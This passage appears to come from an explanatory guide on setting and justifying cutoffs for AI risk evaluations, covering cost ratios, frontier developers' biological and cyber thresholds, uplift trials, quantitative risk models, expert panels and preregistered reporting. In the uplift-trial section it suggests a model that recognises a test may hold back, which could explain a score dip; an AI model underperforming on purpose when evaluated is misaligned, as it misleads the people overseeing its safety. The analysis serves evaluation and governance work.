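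In medicine, the person an error would harm can often help to set the ratio. Vickers and colleagues describe a man with young children who wants any dangerous cancer found early and would accept a biopsy at a low risk of cancer, while an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures might refuse one at the same risk. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) builds such preferences into the formula by multiplying the harm of treatment by the weight that the patient gives it. Two patients with the same disease can then have different break-even risks that are each right for them.

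The invented team has to use one cutoff for everybody. The company pays for the phone calls, users put up with the needless ones, and some of the injuries happen to neighbours who have never used the chatbot. If the company sets the ratio alone, it has a financial reason to set it low. But letting the neighbours set it wouldn't be fair either. False alarms don't affect them, so they could reasonably ask the company to phone everyone, even though this would mean 9,934 needless calls about users' mental health.

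The company has some claim to make the decision, because it knows what its staff can handle and will be blamed for the result. That is a reason for it to supply the figures on cost. But it doesn't give the company special insight into how bad it is to be attacked, or to get a call suggesting that you are psychotic. To learn this, the team should ask people who have had psychosis, their families, and users it has phoned by mistake. It should ask them before showing anyone which cutoff each ratio produces, because otherwise people may pick the ratio that gives the cutoff they already wanted.

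The company and the people affected won't agree on a ratio, but they may not need to. Any ratio between 49 and 166 leads to a cutoff of 7, so a company that says 60 and a patients' group that says 150 would choose the same cutoff. If the company says 20 and the families say 200, the cutoffs are 9 and 4. The lower cutoff would mean 3,800 more phone calls and reach 34 more of the 66 people who come to harm or harm someone else. A disagreement of that size is about how much each group's interests should count, and more calibration data won't resolve it. The company shouldn't settle it privately. An outside body that answers to the people at risk, such as a regulator, has a better claim to decide, and the company should publish the ratio with the cutoff so that those people can object.

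## Setting a threshold when the harm cannot be observed

A team can apply the cost rule only if it knows how often harm follows each score. The company in the invented example could find this out by following its users. A company that fears its model could help someone start a pandemic can't do this, because sophisticated biological attacks have almost never succeeded, and nobody would run a study that waits for more of them. It still has to decide which models need stronger safeguards. The best it can do is divide the path from the model to the harm into parts, measure as many as possible, estimate the rest and publish the reasoning that connects them.

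### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the acceptable probability and size of harm. If the invented team decides that phoning a user is worthwhile above a 2% risk of harm, its risk threshold is 2%. The score of 7 corresponds to a capability threshold because it stands in for the risk and is easier to measure.

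Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

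AI companies mostly define their thresholds by capability. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed that limit, and base its decisions mainly on those capabilities. Setting the limit first makes it harder for the company to decide, once it has a model to sell, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. It also lets the company check whether its capability thresholds are too strict or too lax.

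Koessler and colleagues don't recommend stopping a release automatically when a risk estimate exceeds the limit, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. A strict rule would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, likewise considers risk thresholds hard to apply for now. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds, since doing so requires weighing the harms against the benefits and the cost of safeguards.

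### How developers word their thresholds for biological weapons

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as they stood in July 2026. The OpenAI policy dated from April 2025, the Google DeepMind one from September 2025 and the Anthropic one from April 2026. For biological weapons, the thresholds come to this:

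| Developer and level | Who gets help | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly help" them make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Help enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
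| Anthropic, CB-2 | For example, moderately funded teams with expert support | "Significantly help" them cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering alone |

The first three rows describe roughly the same danger, but none of the five contains a number, so two evaluators with the same test results could disagree about whether the help was "significant" or "meaningful". Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it mentions expected harm, but it does not define how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's wording is the most specific about the comparison, which is with the tools of 2021. A model would cross OpenAI's threshold if it gave a novice far more help than those tools did, even if it added little to what other chatbots already offer.

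Anthropic acknowledged the problem in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the document that reports the model's safety tests. It wrote that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1, and that the wording of CB-2, taken at face value, would cover help that "many models already" give. Anthropic considered that reading too literal, concluded that Opus 4.7 did not cross CB-2, and said it would probably revise the wording. The conclusion may well be right, but an outsider can't check it against the policy, because Anthropic relied on what it had meant the threshold to cover.

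### Uplift multiples

Developers have tried to make such wording measurable with uplift trials. In an uplift trial, some people work on a task with a model and others work without it, and the uplift multiple is the first group's average score divided by the second group's. Anthropic's trials asked people to write plans for producing a biological weapon. Anterola and colleagues collected the results from its system cards:

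| Model | Uplift result | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1.82 times, on raw protocol scores | Could not rule out CB-1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 1.97 times, just under a limit of 2 set in advance | Ruling out CB-2 was "less clear" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors | Ruling out CB-2 was "less clear" |
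| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | No single plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed | CB-2 not crossed |

The case for using a multiple is that expected harm is the number of attacks times the probability that each succeeds times the harm per success. If the other two stay the same, doubling the probability doubles the expected harm. A limit of 2 then means that the company won't accept a doubling without stronger safeguards.

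A score for a written plan is not a probability of success. If a protocol has ten steps and fails when any step is wrong, a person who gets three steps right alone and six with a model has an uplift of 2 but fails both times. Another person who goes from nine steps to ten has an uplift of only 1.1 but succeeds with the model. A multiple is also hard to interpret without the starting risk, because doubling a risk of one in a million is much less serious than doubling a risk of one in a hundred.

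The trials were small, and Anterola and colleagues found no confidence intervals for the multiples, so little can be concluded from the gap between 1.97 and 2. A model that recognises a test may also hold back, which could explain the dip at Opus 4.6. Anthropic's April 2026 policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would indicate that a model has crossed the threshold. It instead requires "a compelling argument" that the model doesn't significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. Such an argument can draw on more evidence than a single ratio, but the company can also adjust it more easily after seeing the results.

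### Building the link from parts

A risk model replaces the single multiple with a chain of estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure developed at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Researchers choose a specific scenario, with an attacker, a target and a method, and divide it into steps. They estimate the risk without AI, pick test scores that indicate how much a model could help, and ask experts how those scores would change each step. Finally, they combine the estimates, including their uncertainty. The core of the calculation is:

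expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

added harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

Anterola and colleagues applied this formula to cybercrime. One of the ten kinds of attack they considered is ransomware against large organisations, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment.

1. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% chance of success and $4 million of harm per success. That comes to $100 billion a year.
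2. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, or 5,000.
3. They give these extra attempts a 60% chance of success, because Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.
4. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year if the public can use such a model through an ordinary paid interface.

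Very little of this is measured. The total harm from cybercrime without AI, $500 billion a year, comes from an outside estimate with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the split between the ten kinds of attack to add up to that total. They also chose the number of extra attempts and most of the success rates. They acknowledge this, call the result illustrative and warn against using it to decide on a release.

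The structure also contains choices that are easy to miss, such as counting only extra attacks in the $12 billion. If the criminals behind the existing 50,000 attempts used the model as well, and their success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm from this one kind of attack would be $32 billion.

#### Finding the input that matters most

With so many guesses, the useful question is which of them could change the decision. A team can find out by changing one input at a time and leaving the others alone. Anterola and colleagues compare their results with $1 billion a year, a figure borrowed from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. (The law applies it to a single incident, so the comparison is only a rough one.) Their figures give this range for each input:

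| Input | Range | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Total cybercrime without AI | $100 billion to $1 trillion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Success rate of the extra attacks on large organisations | 0% to 60% | $49.9 billion to $67.9 billion |
| Share of mass attacks that defenders stop with their own AI | 0% to 75% | $67.9 billion down to $30.7 billion |
| Who can use the model | Company staff only, up to anyone who downloads it | Under $0.01 billion to $135.8 billion |

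The first three inputs don't affect the verdict on public access, because the added harm stays far above $1 billion throughout. But if only vetted customers can use the model, the estimate falls to $0.32 billion, which is below the reference value.

That figure depends on guesses about how many criminals would get past the vetting. If about three times as much of the risk got through as Anterola and colleagues assume, the estimate for vetted access would also exceed $1 billion. A developer that wants a better estimate should test its vetting, for example by hiring people to apply with false identities, before paying for a more exact figure for cybercrime.

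#### A threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose a capability threshold for cyber risk that is simpler than their model. A developer should strengthen its safeguards once its AI completes the whole simulated network attack at least some of the time, within a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had done this, but two released in April 2026 did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 in an early evaluation and 6 of 10 in a more recent one. A shared threshold would have applied to both models in the same way. Instead, GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's own High threshold, which triggered new safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross.

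To keep the verdict from depending on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. This adds no protection, because the lower end of such an interval is above zero whenever there is at least one success. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, a model would need at least 3 successes in 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 would not have crossed. But somebody would then have to justify the 5%, which the researchers were trying to avoid.

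Their harm estimate does not determine this threshold either. By their figures, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion a year in harm, mostly through phishing and other simple fraud. They accept this and argue that the first complete attack matters in its own right because it shows a new kind of ability. That is a reasonable basis, but it means the threshold rests on a judgement about capability, with the risk model as a supplement.

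### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues decline to give an estimate for biological weapons. Cybercrime researchers can look at breach reports and insurance claims, and can let models attack simulated networks. But nobody has observed the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm for a sophisticated biological attack. Experts can make their guesses more consistent, but they have no record of attacks to check those guesses against.

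The researchers divide an attack into stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. Multiplying the stages' success probabilities shows why test scores can mislead. In an invented example, an attack has three stages with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1. The attacker must complete all three, so the chance of success is their product, 0.001. A model that makes the first stage certain doubles that chance to 0.002, while one that raises the second stage's probability from 0.02 to 0.2 increases it tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01.

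Most current tests measure knowledge, which matters most in the early stages, and leading models already do very well on them. On one test of practical virology, they score about 52%, compared with 22% for experts. The later stages depend more on materials and manual skill. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no clear effect on completed work, which is consistent with a bottleneck in these later stages.

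Some stages can succeed by several routes, which weakens the reassurance. An attacker who can try three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 27% chance that at least one works, so a model that multiplies the stages' probabilities using only one route per stage will underestimate the risk. AI tools that design proteins or run laboratory equipment may also weaken the reassurance by removing some of the physical obstacles.

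Anterola and colleagues specify what a future threshold would need. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at the hardest stages, and a computer would combine their estimates thousands of times to reflect the uncertainty. The model would cross the threshold if more than 10% of the results exceeded a set increase in the chance of success, such as a doubling. The estimates for the hardest stages don't exist yet, and no available test combines coverage of the whole chain, outside validation and room for better models to score higher.

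### Measuring the speed of progress instead of the harm

Developers also set thresholds for automated AI research, in which models do the work of improving AI. This could make many dangers arrive sooner, but it leads to no single kind of harm that a risk model could quantify. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure how fast capabilities improve instead of expected harm.

OpenAI's policy refers to a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's refers to two years of AI progress in one year, plausibly because of automation. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating". Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Three months at five times the normal speed produce fifteen months of progress, twelve more than usual. A year at double speed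 also produces twelve extra months, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds represent the same amount of extra progress if "several months" means three.

They tested the proposal on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145, and Mythos Preview scored 161 when it came out 134 days later, a gain of about 44 points a year. The earlier trend, based on two older Claude models, was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, well short of five.

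The same figures are less reassuring when measured as extra progress. At 2.7 times the trend speed, those 134 days added about seven months of progress beyond the trend, more than half of the twelve months that either company's threshold implies. If the pace had continued for another four months, the total would have passed twelve months without the speed ever reaching five times the trend.

Anyone with the benchmark scores can calculate this threshold, and the companies have already accepted something similar. But its link to harm is much weaker than in the cyber model, because the factor of five comes from existing company policies. It also detects an acceleration only after the faster progress has produced a model. And a sudden jump could come from more computing power instead of automated research, though Anterola and colleagues argue that unusually fast progress deserves attention whatever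 its cause.

### Asking experts what a test score means

Every risk model needs someone to estimate how a test score changes a real-world probability. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this in a two-hour online workshop. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles whose difficulty is measured by the time the fastest human team took to solve each one.

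The experts considered a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company and now needs working malware. Without AI, the group's chance of success at this step was 25%, a figure from earlier work with professional forecasters. The experts then saw five puzzles, from easy to hard. For each, they estimated its chance of success if the group had a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. They wrote down an answer, discussed it in one of two discussion groups, and answered again.

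For the models of the time, the estimates came to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, they ranged from 40% to 65%. The answers for the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest team about four hours, show how that spread arose:

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Before the discussion, one answer lay between the two camps. Afterwards, the members of each group agreed closely with one another, and the gap between the groups had widened. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that the same model would help only a little, because real attacks are messier than puzzles. If Murray and colleagues had run only one group, they would have reported either about 58% or about 33%,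 and either result would have looked like a consensus.

The workshop was a pilot in which only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood the task. The experts asked how good the company's defences were and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once, and different assumptions about these could explain part of the spread in their answers. They disagreed mainly about whether solving puzzles is good evidence that a model would be useful to criminals. More puzzles wouldn't settle this, but a trial in which people attempt realistic attacks with and without a model might. The question has become more pressing because leading models now solve about 93% of Cybench, which is close to the level for which the experts gave such different answers.

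#### Nine experts and two rounds

In a later, larger SaferAI study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and asked nine experts about one of them, ransomware against small companies. The experts first made estimates alone, then met online to discuss their differences, and then gave a second round of estimates. For each estimate, they stated a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. With up to ten inputs and five levels of AI ability for each, an expert could be asked for as many as 50 of these estimates.

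The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. The spread for quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Since the formula multiplies all the estimates together, disagreement about one quantity can make the result very uncertain even if the probabilities are estimated carefully.

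The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they know their colleagues disagree. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate with AI that was a third of it. Individual answers therefore need checking before anyone averages them.

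Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five invented specialists, and used its answers for the other eight kinds of attack. Where both human and simulated answers were available, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. For two kinds of attack, the simulated answers implied that current AI lowers the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to the language model giving narrower ranges than the baseline had, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

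### Panels that set the cutoff directly

Experts can also choose the cutoff itself, as the panels in educational testing do. The invented team could borrow two of their methods.

In the Angoff method, panellists imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass. For each question, they estimate the probability that this person would answer correctly. Each panellist's estimates add up to a proposed pass mark, and the panel uses the average of these marks.

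To use the method, the invented team would need a score made up of separate questions. Suppose the judge model answers five yes-or-no questions about each conversation. Three psychiatrists imagine a conversation that is only just worrying enough for a phone call and estimate the chance of a "yes" to each:

| Question for the judge | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|
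| Does the chatbot treat the belief as true? | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Does it add new details to the belief? | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Does it dismiss other explanations? | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Does it discourage talking to family or doctors? | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Does it suggest acting on the belief? | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The average is 2.5, so the team would flag conversations with three or more "yes" answers. The table also shows that adding up answers can miss serious cases. A conversation in which the chatbot suggests confronting the neighbours might get only two "yes" answers, but most psychiatrists would want someone to phone that user. The team could also flag every conversation with a "yes" to the last question, regardless of the total.

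The contrasting groups method starts from real cases. The psychiatrists read conversations without seeing the scores and sort them into those that need a call and those that don't. The team then looks for the score that best separates the two groups. This version uses the original scale from 1 to 10:

| Judge's score | Needs a call | Doesn't need a call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 8 | 110 |
| 6 | 12 | 25 |
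| 7 | 20 | 10 |
| 8 to 10 | 60 | 5 |

A cutoff of 7 results in 35 mistakes, with 20 conversations that need a call missed and 15 others wrongly flagged. A cutoff of 6 produces 48 mistakes and a cutoff of 8 produces 45. This gives the team a reason to use 7, but the reason rests on the psychiatrists' judgement, not on observed outcomes. It is also fragile. A cutoff of 8 would produce the fewest mistakes if conversations that don't need a call were ten times as common, and counting mistakes equally assumes that a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

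#### The objection that such standards are arbitrary

In 1978 the educational researcher Gene Glass argued that every method of setting a pass mark is either openly arbitrary or derives the mark from arbitrary premises. A panel can calculate the average of its judgments to two decimal places, but those judgments are about a borderline candidate the panellists have imagined.

James Popham, another specialist in testing, replied that "arbitrary" has two meanings. It can mean capricious, as when someone chooses a number because it sounds high, or it can mean based on judgement, as a judge's sentence or a speed limit is. Standards based on judgement can be set well or badly, and other people can examine how the panel set them.

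Popham's reply is enough to justify using panels, but it doesn't fully answer Glass. A careful procedure can still lead two competent groups to different numbers, as it did in the Cybench workshop. A team that relies on a panel should therefore run at least two separate groups and publish both results. If the groups choose 6 and 7, the team can pick either and say why. If they choose 4 and 9, the psychiatrists don't agree on what the team is looking for, and averaging the results to 6.5 would hide their disagreement.

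### What a risk model gains over a round number

A risk model with guessed inputs may not put the threshold in a better place than declaring an AI model dangerous once it completes half of some test. But people can dispute the risk model's individual assumptions, while someone who rejects the 50% cutoff can only propose another number. For example, a critic of the cyber estimate can argue that ransomware attempts would rise by 2% instead of 10%, calculate how much that changes the result, and look for data on the increase.

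The figure of $67.9 billion can mislead because it looks more like a finding than "half the test" does. Its decimal place comes from the arithmetic and doesn't show how accurate the estimate is. Anterola and colleagues calculated single values throughout and left a full treatment of the uncertainty for later. A company can also get the answer it wants by slightly adjusting several inputs, each within a plausible range. Publishing the inputs before testing the model makes this harder.

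People can test some parts of the cyber model now and others hardly at all:

- **The success rate** can come from simulated attacks, though a simulated network may have weaker defences than a real one.
- **The effect of access controls** can come from audits that try to get round them.
- **The help a model gives** can come from trials with human participants, at least for attackers with ordinary skills. Nobody can recruit a foreign intelligence service for a trial.
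- **The number of attackers** is much harder, because criminals don't publish their staffing or their failures.
- **The total** is the hardest to check. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, reviewers can see that it was wrong. But $67.9 billion is only a 14% rise on a total that researchers know to within a factor of ten, so it could be exactly right or entirely wrong without anyone noticing.

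The parts of a risk model can be well supported even when its overall estimate of harm is untested. A developer should say which parts it has measured and set a threshold cautious enough to account for those it hasn't.

### Acting without proof

Several of the best-known threshold crossings in AI are precautionary, meaning the developer acted because it could not rule out a dangerous level. Anthropic applied the CB-1 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on this basis in May 2025. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology later that year, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026.

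The cost rule supports such decisions. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model exceeds the threshold, and that leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 20 times as bad as protecting a harmless one. Safeguards are then justified at any probability above 4.8%, so the company should add them even though the model is probably below the threshold. Waiting for proof would make sense only if the safeguards were very burdensome or the harm were mild.

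A precautionary crossing, however, is weak evidence about the model. "We could not rule it out" may mean that the tests found worrying abilities, or that they were too crude to give an answer. The number of crossings over the years therefore partly reflects gaps in the tests, so it does not show how much more dangerous AI has become. When a company reports that a model "reached" a level, it should state whether the tests showed that the model has the ability, the tests left the question open, or nobody ran a test that could settle it.

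The choice between requiring proof of danger and requiring proof of safety also affects which tests a company wants to run. If safeguards apply only after tests show that a model is dangerous, a company with weak tests can release models more freely than one with good tests. Requiring safeguards until tests show that a model is safe gives a company a reason to pay for better tests, because weak ones would leave the safeguards in place. But the company may then design a test that is easy to pass, or stop trying to bring out the model's full capabilities. Outside testers can partly remedy this if they can use the model without its safeguards and have enough time to find out what it can do.

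## Reporting, auditing and revising a cutoff

Readers of an evaluation weren't there when the team chose the cutoff and ran the judge model. To weigh a crossing, they need the team to report eight things:

1. the basis of the cutoff, with the source or the reason for the number
2. the date on which the team fixed it, and whether anyone had seen scores by then
3. the complete rule, including the judge model's version and prompt
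4. the number of conversations at every score from 1 to 10
5. the result at neighbouring cutoffs, here 6 and 8
6. the judge's errors against human labels, especially near the cutoff
7. the outcome data, or a plain statement that there are none
8. the population, meaning which users, months and chatbot version the sample covers and whom it leaves out.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turned requirements like these into a 28-criterion standard for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. To get full credit on thresholds, a developer must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, why, and whether it set those ranges before or after running the test. In the paper's model answer, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving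 laboratory problems. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence for that skill, and more tests are needed, because the multiple-choice questions are much easier than laboratory work. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can get full marks if the developer describes it completely.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the developers stated concrete conditions under which they would give up their conclusions. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asks for one correct answer per question. The test's designers later used a harder version that asks for all the correct answers, and measured 44% for o3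 and 35% for o1. A cutoff could therefore separate the two models only on the harder version, for example at 40%. These reports predate the standard, so newer ones may be better.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), another reporting scheme, also asks for notable disagreements about what the results mean, including unresolved ones. If one of the invented team's three psychiatrists thinks the cutoff should be 5, the team should report that.

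### Matching the wording to the basis

Suppose the hypothetical team writes, "We found that 1,000 of our chatbot's 10,000 conversations were harmful." The claim it can make instead depends on what the cutoff is based on.

| Basis | What a flag supports | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | The score reached a chosen number | "The judge model gave 1,000 of 10,000 conversations a score of 7 or more, a cutoff we copied from Bloom. We have not compared the scores with harm." |
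| Norm-based | The conversation is unusual for a stated population | "This month 10% of conversations reached a score that only 5% reached in our January sample." |
| Judgement-based | Experts would consider the conversation serious enough for a stated action | "1,000 conversations scored at or above the level at which our panel of psychiatrists would want someone to phone the user." |
| Model-based | The risk is high if the assumptions hold | "If our risk model's assumptions are right, an injury will follow between 10 and 80 of the 1,000 flagged conversations. We have not checked this against real injuries." |
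| Outcome-calibrated | Harm followed such scores at a measured rate | "Within thirty days, an injury needing treatment followed 3.6% of conversations that scored 7 or more (95% interval 2.6% to 4.9%) and 0.3% of the others." |

The last sentence still doesn't attribute the injuries to the chatbot, because that would require evidence that it caused them. In the model-based version, the assumptions belong in the same sentence as the number, since people who quote the number will rarely copy a caveat from the appendix.

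In 2026, OpenAI changed how it described its model Astra as the evidence changed. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" abilities at the Critical level, the highest in its safety policy. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentioned preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets" it. Reporting either of the first two statements as "Astra is Critical" would have been wrong. Even the third is about what the model can do with the right tools and access, not how much damage will follow.

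### Fixing the cutoff in advance

Fixing the cutoff in advance keeps a team from picking a flattering one, but outsiders need some way to check the date.

1. The team writes down the complete rule, the sample it will use, and what it will conclude on each side of the cutoff.
2. It deposits the file with a public registry or an independent body that records the date.
3. It scores the conversations and reports the result under the registered rule.
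4. It labels any other analysis as added later.

If the plan has to stay secret for a while, the team can publish a hash of the file instead. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash if the team uses a modern method. Once the team releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether the file has changed.

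A dated file doesn't prevent all cheating. The team could register ten plans with ten cutoffs and later reveal only the one that suits it, so the registry should show every plan the team has filed. The team could also have scored the conversations before registering. The best protection is to register in May and use conversations from June, which nobody could have scored before registration.

### Releasing the data behind the verdict

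An outsider can check more if the team publishes the result for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this should be the default for AI benchmarks. A release would contain each question, the test conditions, each model's response and its score. The OpenEval archive already holds more than 10.7 million such responses.

Results on individual items can reveal faults that a total score hides. One task in a reasoning benchmark called bAbI asks models to deduce which animal somebody is afraid of. Researchers grouped the questions by the pattern of right and wrong answers across models, and questions with the same correct answer mostly fell into the same group. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals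 they tended to name, not only on their ability to deduce. A pass mark on the total score would have the same fault, and nobody could detect it from the total alone.

Critics object that developers may train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and so inflate later scores. The paper replies that publication also helps developers remove known questions from their training data and helps outsiders investigate suspicious results. But some developers may not want to remove the questions, so the paper accepts holding some back, giving others only to verified researchers, or releasing them after a fixed delay. It acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work in practice.

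Some material should stay private for other reasons. A question about enhancing a pathogen could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold those details if an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, has seen them and confirms this in the report. The invented team's transcripts contain the private thoughts of people who may be ill, and a delusion about particular neighbours can identify someone even without a name. The team could publish each conversation's score, its human label and whether harm followed, so that readers could recalculate every table without the transcripts. An auditor could read those under a confidentiality agreement.

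### What experts want from thresholds

Few people dispute that thresholds need reasons and outside checks, but people agree much less on what counts as a good reason. In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts about 98 statements for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a white paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and its partners. Of 379 people invited from government, business, universities and civil society, 166 took part, and they rated the statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

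| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| AI companies may downplay risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Accredited third parties should verify crossings | 1.28 |
| Capability thresholds should rest on threat models, which describe how harm could come about | 1.05 |
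| Companies should disclose crossings publicly | 0.81 |
| Capability thresholds should rest on human uplift studies | 0.61 |
| Capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents supported justification in general (1.42) more strongly than they supported any particular method. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each averaged about 0.6 as ways to justify risk thresholds. Respondents also preferred reporting a crossed capability threshold to an independent public body (1.16) over reporting it to everyone. Private-sector respondents supported reporting to such a body less than the others did (0.50 against 1.33).

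The averages measure opinion among people who agreed to answer, and only about 115 of them reached the last questions. The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so its results may overstate support for them. It also came before most of the threshold crossings described here. But the strong agreement on conflicts of interest is a good reason not to let a company be the only judge of its own threshold.

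### When to recalibrate

Respondents wanted developers to check models against thresholds before deployment (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and with every new version (1.30). Those checks don't test whether the threshold itself is still right, so a team also has to review the threshold, and should do so when any of five kinds of change occurs.

**A new judge or prompt** can shift the scores, which the team can detect with its fixed set of labelled transcripts.

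**New users** can change the risk at each score. Suppose the invented company offers its chatbot to psychiatric patients, among whom harm is four times as common at every score. The rate of harm after scores of 4 to 6 rises from 0.6% to 2.4%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even risk is about 2%, so the best cutoff falls from 7 to 4.

**New safeguards** can raise the best cutoff. If the chatbot starts referring distressed users to a crisis line and this halves the rate of harm at every score, the rate after scores of 7 and 8 falls to 1%, and the best cutoff rises to 9. But if the rate fell because staff were phoning users with those scores, raising the cutoff would stop the calls that made them safer.

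**Training against the test** can break the link between the score and harm altogether.

A team should count **incidents below the cutoff** as well as investigate them. In the invented calibration data, 30 of the 66 harms followed conversations that scored below 7, so one such incident doesn't prove that the cutoff is wrong. If the next 9,000 unflagged conversations led to 45 harms instead of about 30, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the team should recalibrate. A team without outcome data has no expected count, so it should read the transcript of every known incident and find out why the judge gave it a low score.

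### Goodhart's law

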